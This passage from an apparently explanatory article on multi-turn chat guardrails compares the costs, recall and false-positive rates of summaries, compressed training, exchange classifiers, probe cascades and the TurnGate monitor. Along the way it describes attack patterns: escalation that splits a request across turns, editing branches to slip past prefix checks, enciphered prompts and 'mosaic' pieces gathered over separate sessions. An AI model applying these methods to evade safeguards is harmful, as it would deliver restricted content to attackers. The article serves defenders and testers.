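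A summary can preserve facts from any earlier turn in a fixed amount of space. But the summariser has to select facts before the purpose of the conversation is clear, and a user may be able to influence what it writes. The operator can reduce this risk by instructing the summariser to record the facts the policy depends on, such as the digits already disclosed. The summary then works much like the stored events in a rule-based detector.

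Summaries aren't necessarily cheap either, because Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input. Suppose a single call at each turn reads the old 300-token summary and the new turn, gives a verdict and writes a new summary. Over 20 turns it reads about 16,000 tokens and writes 6,000, which together cost as much as 46,000 input tokens. Updating the summary every few turns would cost less, but the guardrail would also need to read the turns since the last update.

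The operator can instead keep the full prefix and check it less often. Checks at turns 5, 10, 15 and 20 read 25,000 tokens without caching. Up to four turns in a row then wait for the next check, and if the user leaves before it, the guardrail never checks them. In the door-code conversation, the check at turn 5 finds five digits, and the next check comes four turns after the visitor has received the sixth. Randomizing the schedule makes it harder to exploit but still leaves gaps between checks.

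The table gives the cost for 20 turns of 500 tokens, in ordinary input tokens at Anthropic's prices. It leaves out the cost of the policy and the verdicts.

| What the guardrail reads | Cost | What it may miss |
|---|---:|---|
| Each turn once, by itself | 10,000 | Any connection between turns |
| Full prefix at every turn, no caching | 105,000 | A single violation in a long text |
| Full prefix at every turn, with caching | 22,000 | A single violation in a long text |
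| Newest four turns | 37,000 | Pieces more than four turns apart |
| 300-token summary and the newest turn | 46,000 | Details left out of the summary |
| Full prefix every five turns, no caching | 25,000 | Harm between checks |
| Full prefix every five turns, with caching | 14,000 | Harm between checks |

Caching is worth trying before any method that discards part of the conversation, though whether it is the better first choice depends on the provider's prices and how quickly users reply. A detector that keeps a running score can also read each turn only once, but it can't reconsider earlier turns.

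### Training on compressed conversations

*Defensive M2S*, from January 2026, replaces the summariser with a fixed rule that keeps every user message and discards every reply. The software formats the user messages as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or Python-like code. The researcher fine-tuned three guard models on 779 compressed conversations, about half of them harmful, with an average of 10.6 user messages each. In use, the software compresses each new conversation the same way before the guard model classifies it.

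The hyphenated list, which omits the replies, cut Qwen3Guard's input from 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173, or by 94.6%. The reduction was this large because replies made up most of the text in the test conversations. If users wrote half of the text, discarding the replies would cut the input by only about half.

Training on compressed conversations used 169,000 tokens instead of 15.7 million, 93 times fewer. The larger figure includes 7.3 million tokens for generating replies that some attack collections lack. It also includes training on every prefix of each conversation, while the compressed version uses each complete conversation once. The paper's claim that compression replaces quadratic growth with linear growth therefore applies to training. If a guardrail rereads the compressed prefix at every turn, its token use still grows quadratically, although from a much lower starting point.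 At the same compression rate, the 20-turn example would take about 5,600 tokens.

The effect on recall differed greatly between models. The table shows average recall on SafeDialBench over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphenated list | Numbered list | Python-like layout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama Guard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
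| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |

Compression improved recall in only one of nine combinations, Qwen3Guard with hyphenated lists, where recall was 93.8%. Recall fell by 60 percentage points when numbers replaced the hyphens, although the messages were the same, so the 93.8% may depend on something other than a better understanding of the conversation. That combination also used different random seeds from the others. When Qwen3Guard was trained on all three layouts together, its recall on hyphenated lists was 31.4%.

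The 93.8% is also hard to interpret without a false-positive rate for this test. Operators who want to use this method should test their exact combination of model and layout and include unfinished conversations, because the compressed training data contained none.

In an escalation attack, discarding the assistant's replies discards the violation itself. In the door-code example, the guardrail would receive six requests with no record of whether the assistant had answered or refused them. The paper acknowledges that compression can hide signs that the assistant is starting to comply.

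### Exchange classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the replies and looked for ways to read them in context with less compute. The researchers work at Anthropic, whose models the system protects. Its earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the output. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written policy about what to allow and block.

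Testers had found two weaknesses in that system. They could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text, which the input classifier missed but the model could piece together. They could also get the model to answer in substitute terms that looked harmless without the request that explained them. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. The researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduced the model's capabilities less.

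An exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses by judging the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the input, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The input is cached, so the classifier doesn't reprocess it for each batch. The researchers used their existing input classifier for this without special training. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger model now read the replies.

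To compare the systems, the researchers paid people to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers (0.01871 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (0.00885 per thousand).

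The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are very small. If both systems had the same true rate and the discoveries were independent, chance alone would leave the exchange classifier with two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the exchange classifier used a larger model for replies than the old output classifier did. The time needed to find attacks does suggest that the exchange classifier was harder to beat. The four methods that worked on all eight questions against the old system took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

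### Cascades and probes

A cascade reduces the cost by sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier. If screening one exchange costs $c_1$, the expensive check costs $c_2$, and the screen passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

Cunningham and colleagues used a screening classifier that needed about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the larger classifier uses $c_2$ per exchange, the average was about $0.33c_2 + 0.10c_2 = 0.43c_2$, most of it for screening. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. A newer large classifier and more efficient software account for a factor of three, which leaves roughly a factor of two for the cascade.

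A flag from the screening classifier leads only to another check, so an operator can set its threshold low and accept many false positives. Missed attacks matter more because they never reach the larger classifier.

The researchers then replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe on the main model's activations. The main model has already computed these numbers, so the probe only has to multiply and add them. The paper estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. At each token $t$, the probe calculates

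$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b,$$

where $h_t$ contains the activations from all layers, and training sets $w$ and $b$. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token would not cause a flag. In use, the probe keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges start with the same harmless text and only one ends in harm, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on the shared beginning. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so it could score the beginning as harmless and raise its score only when the harm appeared.

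On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe was nearly as good as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier and combines their scores:

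$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
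| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier alone uses. In a month-long trial in which its verdicts didn't affect users, it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic published in 2025, but the researchers' own version of that system flagged only 0.073%. These rates include correct flags and count queries instead of conversations.

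The robustness results are less certain than the savings. The researchers tested the systems with different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the separate classifiers, Opus 4 with the exchange classifier and the cascade, and Sonnet 4.5 with the final system. They argue that the classifiers matter more than the model. Before testing the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers more help. In the main test of the cascade, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside that test did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

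The study is also limited to a narrow set of weapons topics that rarely come up in ordinary conversations. A broader policy would probably send more traffic to the larger classifier. When screening costs a third as much as the full check, the cascade stops saving money once it passes on more than two thirds of exchanges. If a probe does the screening, the cost is almost proportional to the share passed on, so even a broad policy could be affordable for an operator who can read the main model's activations.

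Cunningham and colleagues didn't report results for multi-turn attacks separately, so the study doesn't show how many an exchange classifier would stop. An operator who builds a cascade for such attacks has to give the screening step enough of the conversation. A screening step that reads only the newest message will pass every piece of a perfectly split request, and the classifier that could have connected the pieces will never run.

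## False positives over a whole conversation

A guardrail that wrongly flags one harmless message in 200 sounds accurate, but every turn of a conversation is another chance for it to make a mistake. Under the any-turn rule, a single mistaken flag counts against the whole conversation. If $f$ is the false-positive rate per turn and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of $n$ turns gets through without a flag with probability $(1-f)^n$. The share of harmless conversations that the guardrail flags is therefore

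$$F = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 0.5\%$, $F$ is 9.5% over 20 turns and 22% over 50. If the operator runs both an input rail and an output rail, each with this error rate, the two checks per turn raise $F$ to 18% over 20 turns.

Some real guardrails have higher error rates. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper about protecting models that work on encrypted text, reports what share of 1,805 harmless prompts each of several guardrails rejected. Of these prompts, 805 were ordinary instructions and 1,000 came from a collection designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to the paper's rates.

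| Guardrail and prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Conversations flagged, 20 turns | Conversations flagged, 50 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard, all prompts | 1.83% | 31% | 60% |
| Llama Guard, ordinary instructions | 1.37% | 24% | 50% |
| GradSafe, all prompts | 0.17% | 3.3% | 8.0% |

GradSafe has a much lower false positive rate here, but the paper attributes this to a more permissive detection rule. If a guardrail's errors are independent across turns, it can flag only about one harmless turn in 2,000 (0.05%) to keep false positives to 1% of 20-turn conversations. For 50-turn conversations, the limit is about one in 5,000. Anthropic's probe and classifier flagged together 0.05% of production traffic, the same rate as the 20-turn limit.

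### When errors cluster

False positives within a real conversation are rarely independent. A pharmacist may ask about dangerous doses in every message, and a novelist may write a villain's threats for thirty turns. Many of the guardrail's false positives therefore occur in the same few conversations. The table compares three invented services, each with an average false-positive rate of about 0.5% per turn.

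| Where the errors fall | Conversations flagged, 20 turns | Conversations flagged, 50 turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equally likely in every conversation | 9.5% | 22% |
| 20% of turns in one conversation in 100, 0.3% in the rest | 6.8% | 15% |
| 50% of turns in one conversation in 100, none in the rest | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Clustering lowers the share of conversations flagged, but makes the guardrail nearly unusable for some people. In the second service, the worst-affected users have a 99% chance of a flag within 20 turns. No matter how the errors cluster, $F$ must be between $f$ and $nf$, which is 0.5% to 10% for 20 turns.

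A guardrail that rereads the conversation can also repeat its own mistakes. If it wrongly flags the third turn of a 20-turn conversation, it may flag the remaining 17 turns as well, because every later check includes the third turn. Its false-positive rate per turn is then very high, although only one conversation is affected. But if the guardrail is a language-model judge whose answers vary from run to run, every check is another chance for it to flag the same borderline passage. Hu and colleagues tested their detector with one verdict per conversation, so its false-positive rate could be higher if it ran after every turn.

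An operator therefore can't reliably calculate the rate per conversation from the rate per turn. Both have to come from complete recorded conversations.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% per conversation correctly flags 90 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless conversations. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, finding the 90 attacks takes about 840 hours.

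If the 1% is a rate per turn, there are many more false flags. Even a rate of 0.5% per turn, with independent errors and 20 turns per conversation, produces about 95,000 false flags, and only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

For half of the flags to be correct, the guardrail could wrongly flag only 90 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about one in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an operator would need to run the guardrail on about 33,000 harmless conversations without a single flag.

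A second check on flagged conversations can reduce false positives. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, 81 attacks and about 200 harmless conversations remain flagged. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks react to the villain's threats in the novelist's draft, the false flag will remain.

### NeMo Guardrails and enciphered prompts

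In one experiment, a guardrail built with NeMo Guardrails stopped every attack by flagging almost everything. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* first reported the results in 2024, and Broomfield and colleagues included them in their 2025 paper. The guardrails ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long outdated.

The researchers enciphered harmful requests from AdvBench by replacing revealing words with others according to a key. They presented each attack both as one long prompt and as the same text split into a series of short messages. For comparison, they also enciphered 1,200 completely harmless requests and 1,200 that had harmless goals but contained toxic words, such as one asking about ways to prevent domestic abuse.

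The researchers tested NeMo's self-check and their own judge, which sorted messages into four kinds of harmful request or none. Each guardrail read either the newest message alone or the newest message together with the earlier conversation. Under the any-turn rule, one flagged message was enough to block the attack.

| Result | NeMo, GPT-3.5 | NeMo, GPT-4 | Own judge, GPT-3.5 | Own judge, GPT-4 |
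|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multi-turn attacks let through, with the conversation | 62.2% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Multi-turn attacks let through, newest message only | 45.5% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Same attacks as one prompt, let through | 50.0% | 51.8% | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Wholly harmless conversations flagged | 0% | 96.1% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Harmless conversations with toxic words flagged | 1.7% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 35.7% |

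With GPT-3.5, both guardrails missed more attacks when they could read the conversation. Broomfield and colleagues conclude that NeMo wasn't optimised for multi-turn attacks. The earlier messages may also have drawn attention away from the newest one, as irrelevant text did in the long-input tests.

With GPT-4, NeMo stopped every multi-turn attack but also flagged 96.1% of the harmless conversations, so its flags carried almost no information. The researchers' own judge, running on the same model, also stopped every attack but flagged only 2.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 could therefore tell the two groups apart, and much of the difference probably came from the instructions. NeMo's policy prohibited "garbled language", and enciphered text is often garbled, so many of the flags on harmless messages were arguably correct under that policy. The judge's instructions also mentioned natural language,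 but garbled text wasn't one of its four harmful categories.

The any-turn rule probably raised the rate too. The paper's example conversation has twelve user messages. A guardrail with an independent 24% chance of flagging each message would flag about 96% of conversations of that length. So NeMo could have reached its rate even if it passed most individual messages. This may also help explain why it stopped every multi-turn attack but let through 51.8% of the same attacks when it had only one prompt to check.

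The 96.1% figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because few customers write to a shop assistant in cipher. The paper also gives one false-positive rate for each guardrail and model, instead of separate rates with and without the conversation, so we can't tell whether reading the conversation caused false flags.

The results for toxic words are more relevant, since ordinary users do write about abuse, weapons and drugs. Even the GPT-4 judge flagged over a third of these harmless conversations. The researchers suspect that both guardrails often relied on harmful-looking words rather than the user's intent.

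Broomfield and colleagues later built a guardrail that removed the disguise by rewriting each prompt in plain English, then checked whether the main model refused that version. They tested it on prompts partly hidden in images, so the results don't transfer directly to conversations. The complete system rejected 17% of harmless prompts, compared with 42% for NeMo and 13% for the main model, GPT-4o, without a guardrail. Attacks succeeded about equally often against the two guardrails, at 6% and 7%.

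### The same kind of prompts, read with their history

Qiu and Li tested their prototype-based detector, the encoder that compares new text with clusters of harmful and harmless examples, on 896 conversations from the same dataset. They report the effect of history separately for the two harmless groups. All rates are per conversation, under the any-turn rule.

| Result | Newest user message only | All user messages so far |
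|---|---:|---:|
| Wholly harmless conversations flagged | 28.57% | 0% |
| Harmless conversations with toxic words flagged | 75.00% | 45.00% |
| All harmless conversations flagged | 51.22% | 21.95% |
| Attacks missed | 6.34% | 4.23% |

Given the conversation history, the detector no longer falsely flagged any of the 168 completely harmless conversations. It had often misclassified them from a single fragment, but the fragments together gave it enough information to pass them. All 72 remaining false flags were on conversations that contained toxic words.

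The reduction in false flags was also fairly robust. Qiu and Li refined their encoder in five rounds and tested it after each one. Including the conversation history lowered the false-positive rate every time, but it reduced missed attacks in only three rounds and increased them in the other two. The lower miss rate in the table, which comes from the fifth round, is therefore less certain than the lower false-positive rate. The detector had also been trained on examples of this kind of disguise from the same dataset.

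The conventional classifier's threshold transferred badly to this test, where it flagged every conversation. It had flagged only 10.67% of harmless prompts when it was given complete prompts, which Qiu and Li used to set the threshold. Independent errors at that rate would flag about 74% of twelve-message conversations, so the accumulation of errors over many messages doesn't fully explain the result. The conversations in this dataset are built from a template and open with the same introductory message. If that message alone scored above the threshold, the classifier would flag every conversation at the first turn.

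### When context removes false flags and when it adds them

Context removes false flags when earlier messages explain an ambiguous new one. At the front desk, a guardrail that reads the earlier question about which bus goes to the station can let the reply "7" through, because the question shows that the 7 isn't part of the door code. Context reduced false flags in the same way in Qiu and Li's wholly harmless conversations.

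But context can also make a guardrail flag a harmless message because of something alarming said much earlier. If someone mentions a violent former partner in the first message and then asks about changing a lock, a message-level guardrail treats the question as ordinary, but a conversation-level one may connect it to the violence and infer that the user wants to break in. A guardrail that judges the user's overall intent is especially prone to such errors, and in the Oxford benchmark it even flagged most refusals.

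More text can also change the score without changing the meaning. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* set a threshold on synthetic chats that were mostly two turns long, uniformly polished and free of emotionally intense or sensitive material. That threshold failed on real chats, which were longer and messier. An operator who gives a guardrail more of the conversation should therefore set a new threshold, even if the classifier stays the same.

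### Harmless work that resembles an attack

Some people regularly have conversations that look like escalation because their requests become more specific or more extreme, as they do in an attack. A pharmacist may ask about a drug's ordinary use and then its lethal dose. A security engineer may ask how a flaw works and then whether a particular server has it. A novelist may ask for each scene to be darker than the last.

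All 121 of the false positives from Corll's detector came from real WildChat conversations. He traces them to role-play, creative writing with authority figures and ordinary discussion of what AI systems can do. The detector matches text patterns, so it can't tell an order given by a character from an order given to the assistant. A language model might make fewer of these mistakes. Corll doesn't report what share of creative-writing conversations the detector flagged, so the false positive rate for novelists could be far above the overall rate of 1.20%.

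*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a similar problem with biographical research. One of its scores tracks the people and places mentioned in a conversation to detect users who gradually collect information about someone. In the test data, the attacks were about invented people, while the harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The software could find more names in the harmless conversations and score those conversations as riskier than the attacks.

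No published study appears to report false-positive rates for clinicians or security staff. Broomfield and colleagues' harmless requests with toxic words come closest, but the cipher makes their rates a poor estimate for people who write normally. An operator who serves these groups has to collect examples of their conversations and report the results separately. If clinicians account for 1% of conversations, a guardrail could flag all of theirs and still have an overall false-positive rate of only 1%. The sample also has to be large enough, since a guardrail that flags none of 100 harmless conversations could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 4%.

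A separate threshold for a group such as doctors can make sense if the operator has verified who belongs to it, for example through hospital accounts. A user's statement in the chat isn't enough, because an attacker can also claim to be a doctor.

### Set the threshold for conversations

The operator should set the threshold according to how many false flags per conversation the service can tolerate. The following method works whether or not errors cluster.

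1. Choose a budget. If the service has 10,000 conversations a day and staff can review 50 flags, the budget is 0.5% of conversations. Because attacks are rare, nearly all of those flags will be false.

2. Collect 1,000 recent harmless conversations at their full length, and run the guardrail on each one turn by turn, with blocking off. Record only the highest score in each conversation, its peak.

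3. Read the conversations with the highest peaks and remove any real attacks. With one attack per 10,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, but an attack that remains could push the threshold up.

4. Set the threshold just above the fifth-highest peak, so that it flags four of the recorded conversations. A new conversation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that its peak is above the fifth-highest is therefore 5 in 1,001, or about 0.5%, provided that no scores tie.

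That 0.5% is an average over many possible samples. For any one sample of 1,000 conversations, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.16% to 1.0%. With 10,000 conversations and a threshold just above the fiftieth-highest peak, the range narrows to about 0.37–0.65%. The operator should still check the threshold on separate conversations, and set it again after changing the guardrail's model, policy or view.

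With a single threshold, longer conversations are flagged more often because they have more turns in which a score can cross it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* recommends thresholds that take length into account. An operator can't know in advance how long a live conversation will last, but can divide the false-positive budget among stages. Half could go to the first ten turns, a quarter to the next ten, an eighth to the next twenty, and so on. The operator then sets each stage's threshold so that, among recorded conversations that reached that stage, the fraction flagged during it is no more than the stage's share of the budget. Apart from sampling error, the total stays within the budget however long conversations last.

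Giving later stages of a conversation smaller false-positive budgets usually means giving them higher thresholds, so an attacker can get more lenient treatment by chatting harmlessly first. Using one threshold for the whole conversation removes this incentive to wait, so it is probably the better default, with false-positive rates reported separately for short and long conversations.

Conversation length can also distort the data used to choose a threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes a public dataset, CoSafe, in which every conversation in one class has three user turns and every conversation in the other has one. A program that only counted turns would separate the two classes perfectly, so a threshold chosen on such data might do little more than identify long conversations.

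Another option is to act only after two flagged turns instead of one. If errors are independent and occur on 0.5% of turns, this cuts the share of harmless 20-turn conversations wrongly acted on from 9.5% to 0.45%. But a novelist whose turns are wrongly flagged one time in five would still have a 93% chance of reaching two flags in 20 turns. The rule also misses an escalation attack in which only the last reply is flagged.

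## When to step in, and what one conversation cannot show

A guardrail can flag the right conversations and still act at the wrong moment. If the front desk's guardrail steps in when a visitor first mentions the door, it interrupts everyone with a harmless question about the door, but waiting until the sixth digit has reached the visitor's screen is too late. Pramod and colleagues found that, on split tasks, all their monitors were poor at placing the first flag inside the harm window.

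The last useful moment for a guardrail to step in is after the model has written the reply that completes the harm and before the user sees it. Guida and colleagues run three of their four checks before the model writes anything. This avoids generating replies that the system would then discard, but those checks have to predict what the reply would contain. When a visitor asks for "the next one", the assistant might give a digit or refuse, and blocking the request prevents no harm if the assistant would have refused.

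### Finding the turn that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to find the completing turn $c$, the first turn at which the conversation, including the candidate reply, contains enough to achieve the harmful goal. At each turn, TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the newest user message and the candidate reply, then passes or blocks that reply.

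The researchers built their training data as follows:

1. They took 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests about chemistry and cybersecurity from a public collection.
2. An attack program divided each harmful request into smaller questions and chose each question in light of the previous answer. It treated the harmless requests in a similar way. With 20 conversations per request, this produced 16,000 conversations.
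3. After each turn of a harmful conversation, a language model judged whether the user now had enough to achieve the goal. The first turn with a positive answer became $c$, and the conversation ended there.
4. A second model checked that the conversation was sufficient at $c$ and that it had been insufficient one turn earlier.

The label depends on what the user already knows. A visitor who has seen a colleague type the first four digits of the door code needs only two more, so $c$ comes much earlier. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their labels as estimates.

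TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first stage of training used single turns, with "pass" as the right answer before $c$ and "block" at $c$. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards and penalties. It rewarded TurnGate for passing a turn before $c$ or blocking at $c$, and penalized it for passing the completing reply, blocking too early or blocking a harmless conversation. The penalty for an early block shrank as the block came closer to $c$. Under one of the paper's scoring rules, a block at turn $b$ scores $b/c$, so blocking at turn three when $c$ is four scores 0.75.

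The table shows results on requests that the researchers had kept out of training. All figures are shares of conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful, blocked at $c$ | Harmful, blocked earlier | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate after the first stage | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Same small model, trained with one label per conversation | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
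| GPT-5.2, reads messages and replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reads user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations in time, about half of them at exactly the right turn. The second stage of training cut misses by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became early blocks, so the monitor stepped in more often more than its timing improved.

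GPT-5.2 blocked 21% of harmful conversations and 17% of harmless ones when it read the whole conversation, which is little better than blocking at random. This may be largely because it was instructed to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. When a harmful request is split well across turns, no single exchange does, even the last. Shen and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.2 with instructions to consider what the reply would complete, so TurnGate's lead over a well-instructed judge is unknown.

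### How far to trust the TurnGate results

The false-positive rate of 16.6% per conversation comes from harmless conversations chosen to resemble attacks. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic. In one of these conversations, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking over three turns. Qwen3Guard blocked the first turn, the GPT-5.2 monitor that reads only user messages blocked the second, and the other GPT-5.2 monitor blocked the third. TurnGate passed all three. A service with few such conversations would have fewer false blocks, though Shen and colleagues didn't measure how many.

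The test set is also smaller than its number of conversations suggests. It holds 15% of the original requests, 60 harmful and 60 harmless, each with up to 20 related conversations.

Monitors trained on a single subject had much lower false-positive rates on that subject, at 2.6% for chemistry and 7.1% for cybersecurity. But the share of missed attacks rose from 11.8% to 41.2% when a monitor trained on cybersecurity was used on chemistry conversations, and from 20.8% to 50.3% in the reverse case. The paper calls this decline in performance moderate, but an operator with a different policy, such as the shop's discount limit, will probably need new training data.

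### Match the response to the certainty of the flag

An operator can respond to a flag mildly or severely, and a mild response needs less evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that the flagged conversation is harmful, $H$ the damage that the response would prevent, and $W$ the cost to a wrongly flagged user. Responding is worthwhile if $pH > (1-p)W$, or

$$p > \frac{W}{W+H}.$$

Suppose the damage is 1,000 units, and that wrongly withholding a reply does 1 unit of harm, wrongly ending a conversation 20 and wrongly suspending an account 500. The operator then needs a probability of at least 0.1% to withhold the reply, 2% to end the conversation and 33% to suspend the account. These figures are invented, but the gaps between them matter because attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a service with 100 attacks in a million conversations, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct. A flag like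 that would justify withholding a reply, but not ending the conversation, let alone suspending the account.

**Withholding one reply** deprives a harmless user of one answer. SpecGuard, Li and colleagues' rule-based monitor, does this. A user who gets no explanation may reword the question several times, which looks much like an attacker's persistence. An explanation helps that user, but an attacker can also use it to learn what to change. Guida and colleagues designed checks that each produce a one-sentence reason. The operator can store the reason for a reviewer and show the user only part of it.

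**Answering in general terms** can be kinder than refusing. *HRGuard* (2026), a paper about manipulation in relationships, counts refusals separately from protective help, such as helping someone recognise a risk, set boundaries or find assistance. It also examines whether blocking help for manipulators suppresses support for their victims. A question about how controlling partners isolate people could come from a manipulator or a victim. An answer that covers warning signs and sources of help is useful to the victim and gives the manipulator little.

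The replacement has to pass the guardrail too, because a general fact may be the missing piece of an attack split across several messages. TurnGate can only pass or block. Shen and colleagues suggest safe alternatives, partial redaction and clarifying questions as extensions, but they haven't tested them.

**Ending the conversation** removes the context the user has built up. A novelist could lose thirty turns of work on a draft, unless the old text stays readable. An attacker loses much less, because the pieces they already have are still useful and a new conversation starts with a clean history.

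A stronger check may add only a fraction of a second if it is another classifier. A human reviewer may take hours, so the operator has to decide what to do with the reply in the meantime. Releasing it would make the review too late to prevent anything, so it is usually better to hold that reply and let the rest of the conversation continue. Human review also intrudes on the user's privacy, because a stranger reads a conversation that was probably harmless.

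**Acting on the account** can cut someone off from work unrelated to the flag, so it should require more than one flag and a person's review. Shen and colleagues recommend that deployments include a way to appeal, which matters most when the account itself is restricted.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged user | Record that must persist |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one reply | One answer, and time spent rewording | What the user has received on every branch, and how many replies the system withheld |
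| Answer in general terms | A less useful answer | The same, including what the general answer disclosed |
| End the conversation | Context and unfinished work | A closed status that covers every branch, with a link to the account if a restart should count |
| Stronger check or a person | Delay, and possibly a stranger reading private text | The exact text at the time of the flag, the reason and the decision |
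| Act on the account | Access to the whole service | The evidence, the reviewer's decision and the result of any appeal |

### Edits, regenerated replies and restarts

Many chat products let a user edit an earlier message or ask for another version of a reply. Either action creates a new branch of the conversation, and the application normally sends the model only the current branch. A guardrail that checks only the text sent to the model then misses the messages left on the old branch.

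In the door-code example, a visitor could ask for the first digit, read it, and then edit the question to ask for the second. After five edits the visitor has read all six digits, but the current branch contains only one question and one digit. A guardrail that reads the full prefix would find nothing wrong, because the prefix includes only the current branch.

The list of disclosed digits therefore has to cover the whole conversation. The program should update it whenever a reply reaches the user, even if the user stops the stream halfway, and should never roll it back when the user edits a message or regenerates a reply. Each regenerated version may disclose different digits.

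A user who corrects a clumsy question shouldn't carry the first version's suspicion score for the rest of the conversation. One reasonable approach is to track disclosures across all branches but score the user's wording only on the current branch. The operator can also keep a separate count of withheld replies, so that repeated attempts are still recorded.

An experiment with TurnGate shows why that count matters. The attack program could return to an earlier point after a block and try another route. It succeeded for 26% of the goals with a budget of one round, which allowed five attempts, and for almost 68% with five rounds. Five independent rounds with a 26% chance each would succeed at least once about 78% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the increase. TurnGate's input includes the delivered history but not earlier blocks. An operator could count withheld replies across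 all branches and send the conversation to a stronger check after the third, though Shen and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

Starting a new conversation erases every record attached to the old one. To keep the six entries for the door code, the operator has to attach them to the visitor's account instead. The entries can also be lost when a user deletes a conversation. The operator can delete only the text and keep the entries, but should tell users that it does so.

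### Harm assembled from permitted pieces

Even a complete record of one conversation isn't enough if the pieces come from several. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, lists splitting across isolated sessions as one of its four main classes of attack. This is the case behind the 2023 argument by Glukhov and colleagues that filters can't control what users build from permitted replies. They call the attack "mosaic prompts" and write a forbidden result $w$ as

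$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\}),$$

where each $e_i$ is a permitted reply and $S$ is the structure that joins them. The user obtains each $e_i$ in a separate context and applies $S$ outside the system. A guardrail that checks one $e_i$ receives neither the other pieces nor $S$. A hostile program, for instance, may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. The paper notes that Isaac Asimov had described a similar loophole in fiction, where several robots each carry out an apparently innocent step and together poison someone.

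In the paper's extreme case, a filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", but each reply can still carry one bit. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, so 20 separate conversations would be enough to identify the code. This assumes that the model can encode its answer as instructed and that no input rail stops the instructions. The researchers thought that GPT-4 would have struggled with the encoding in 2023, but they expected later models to manage it.

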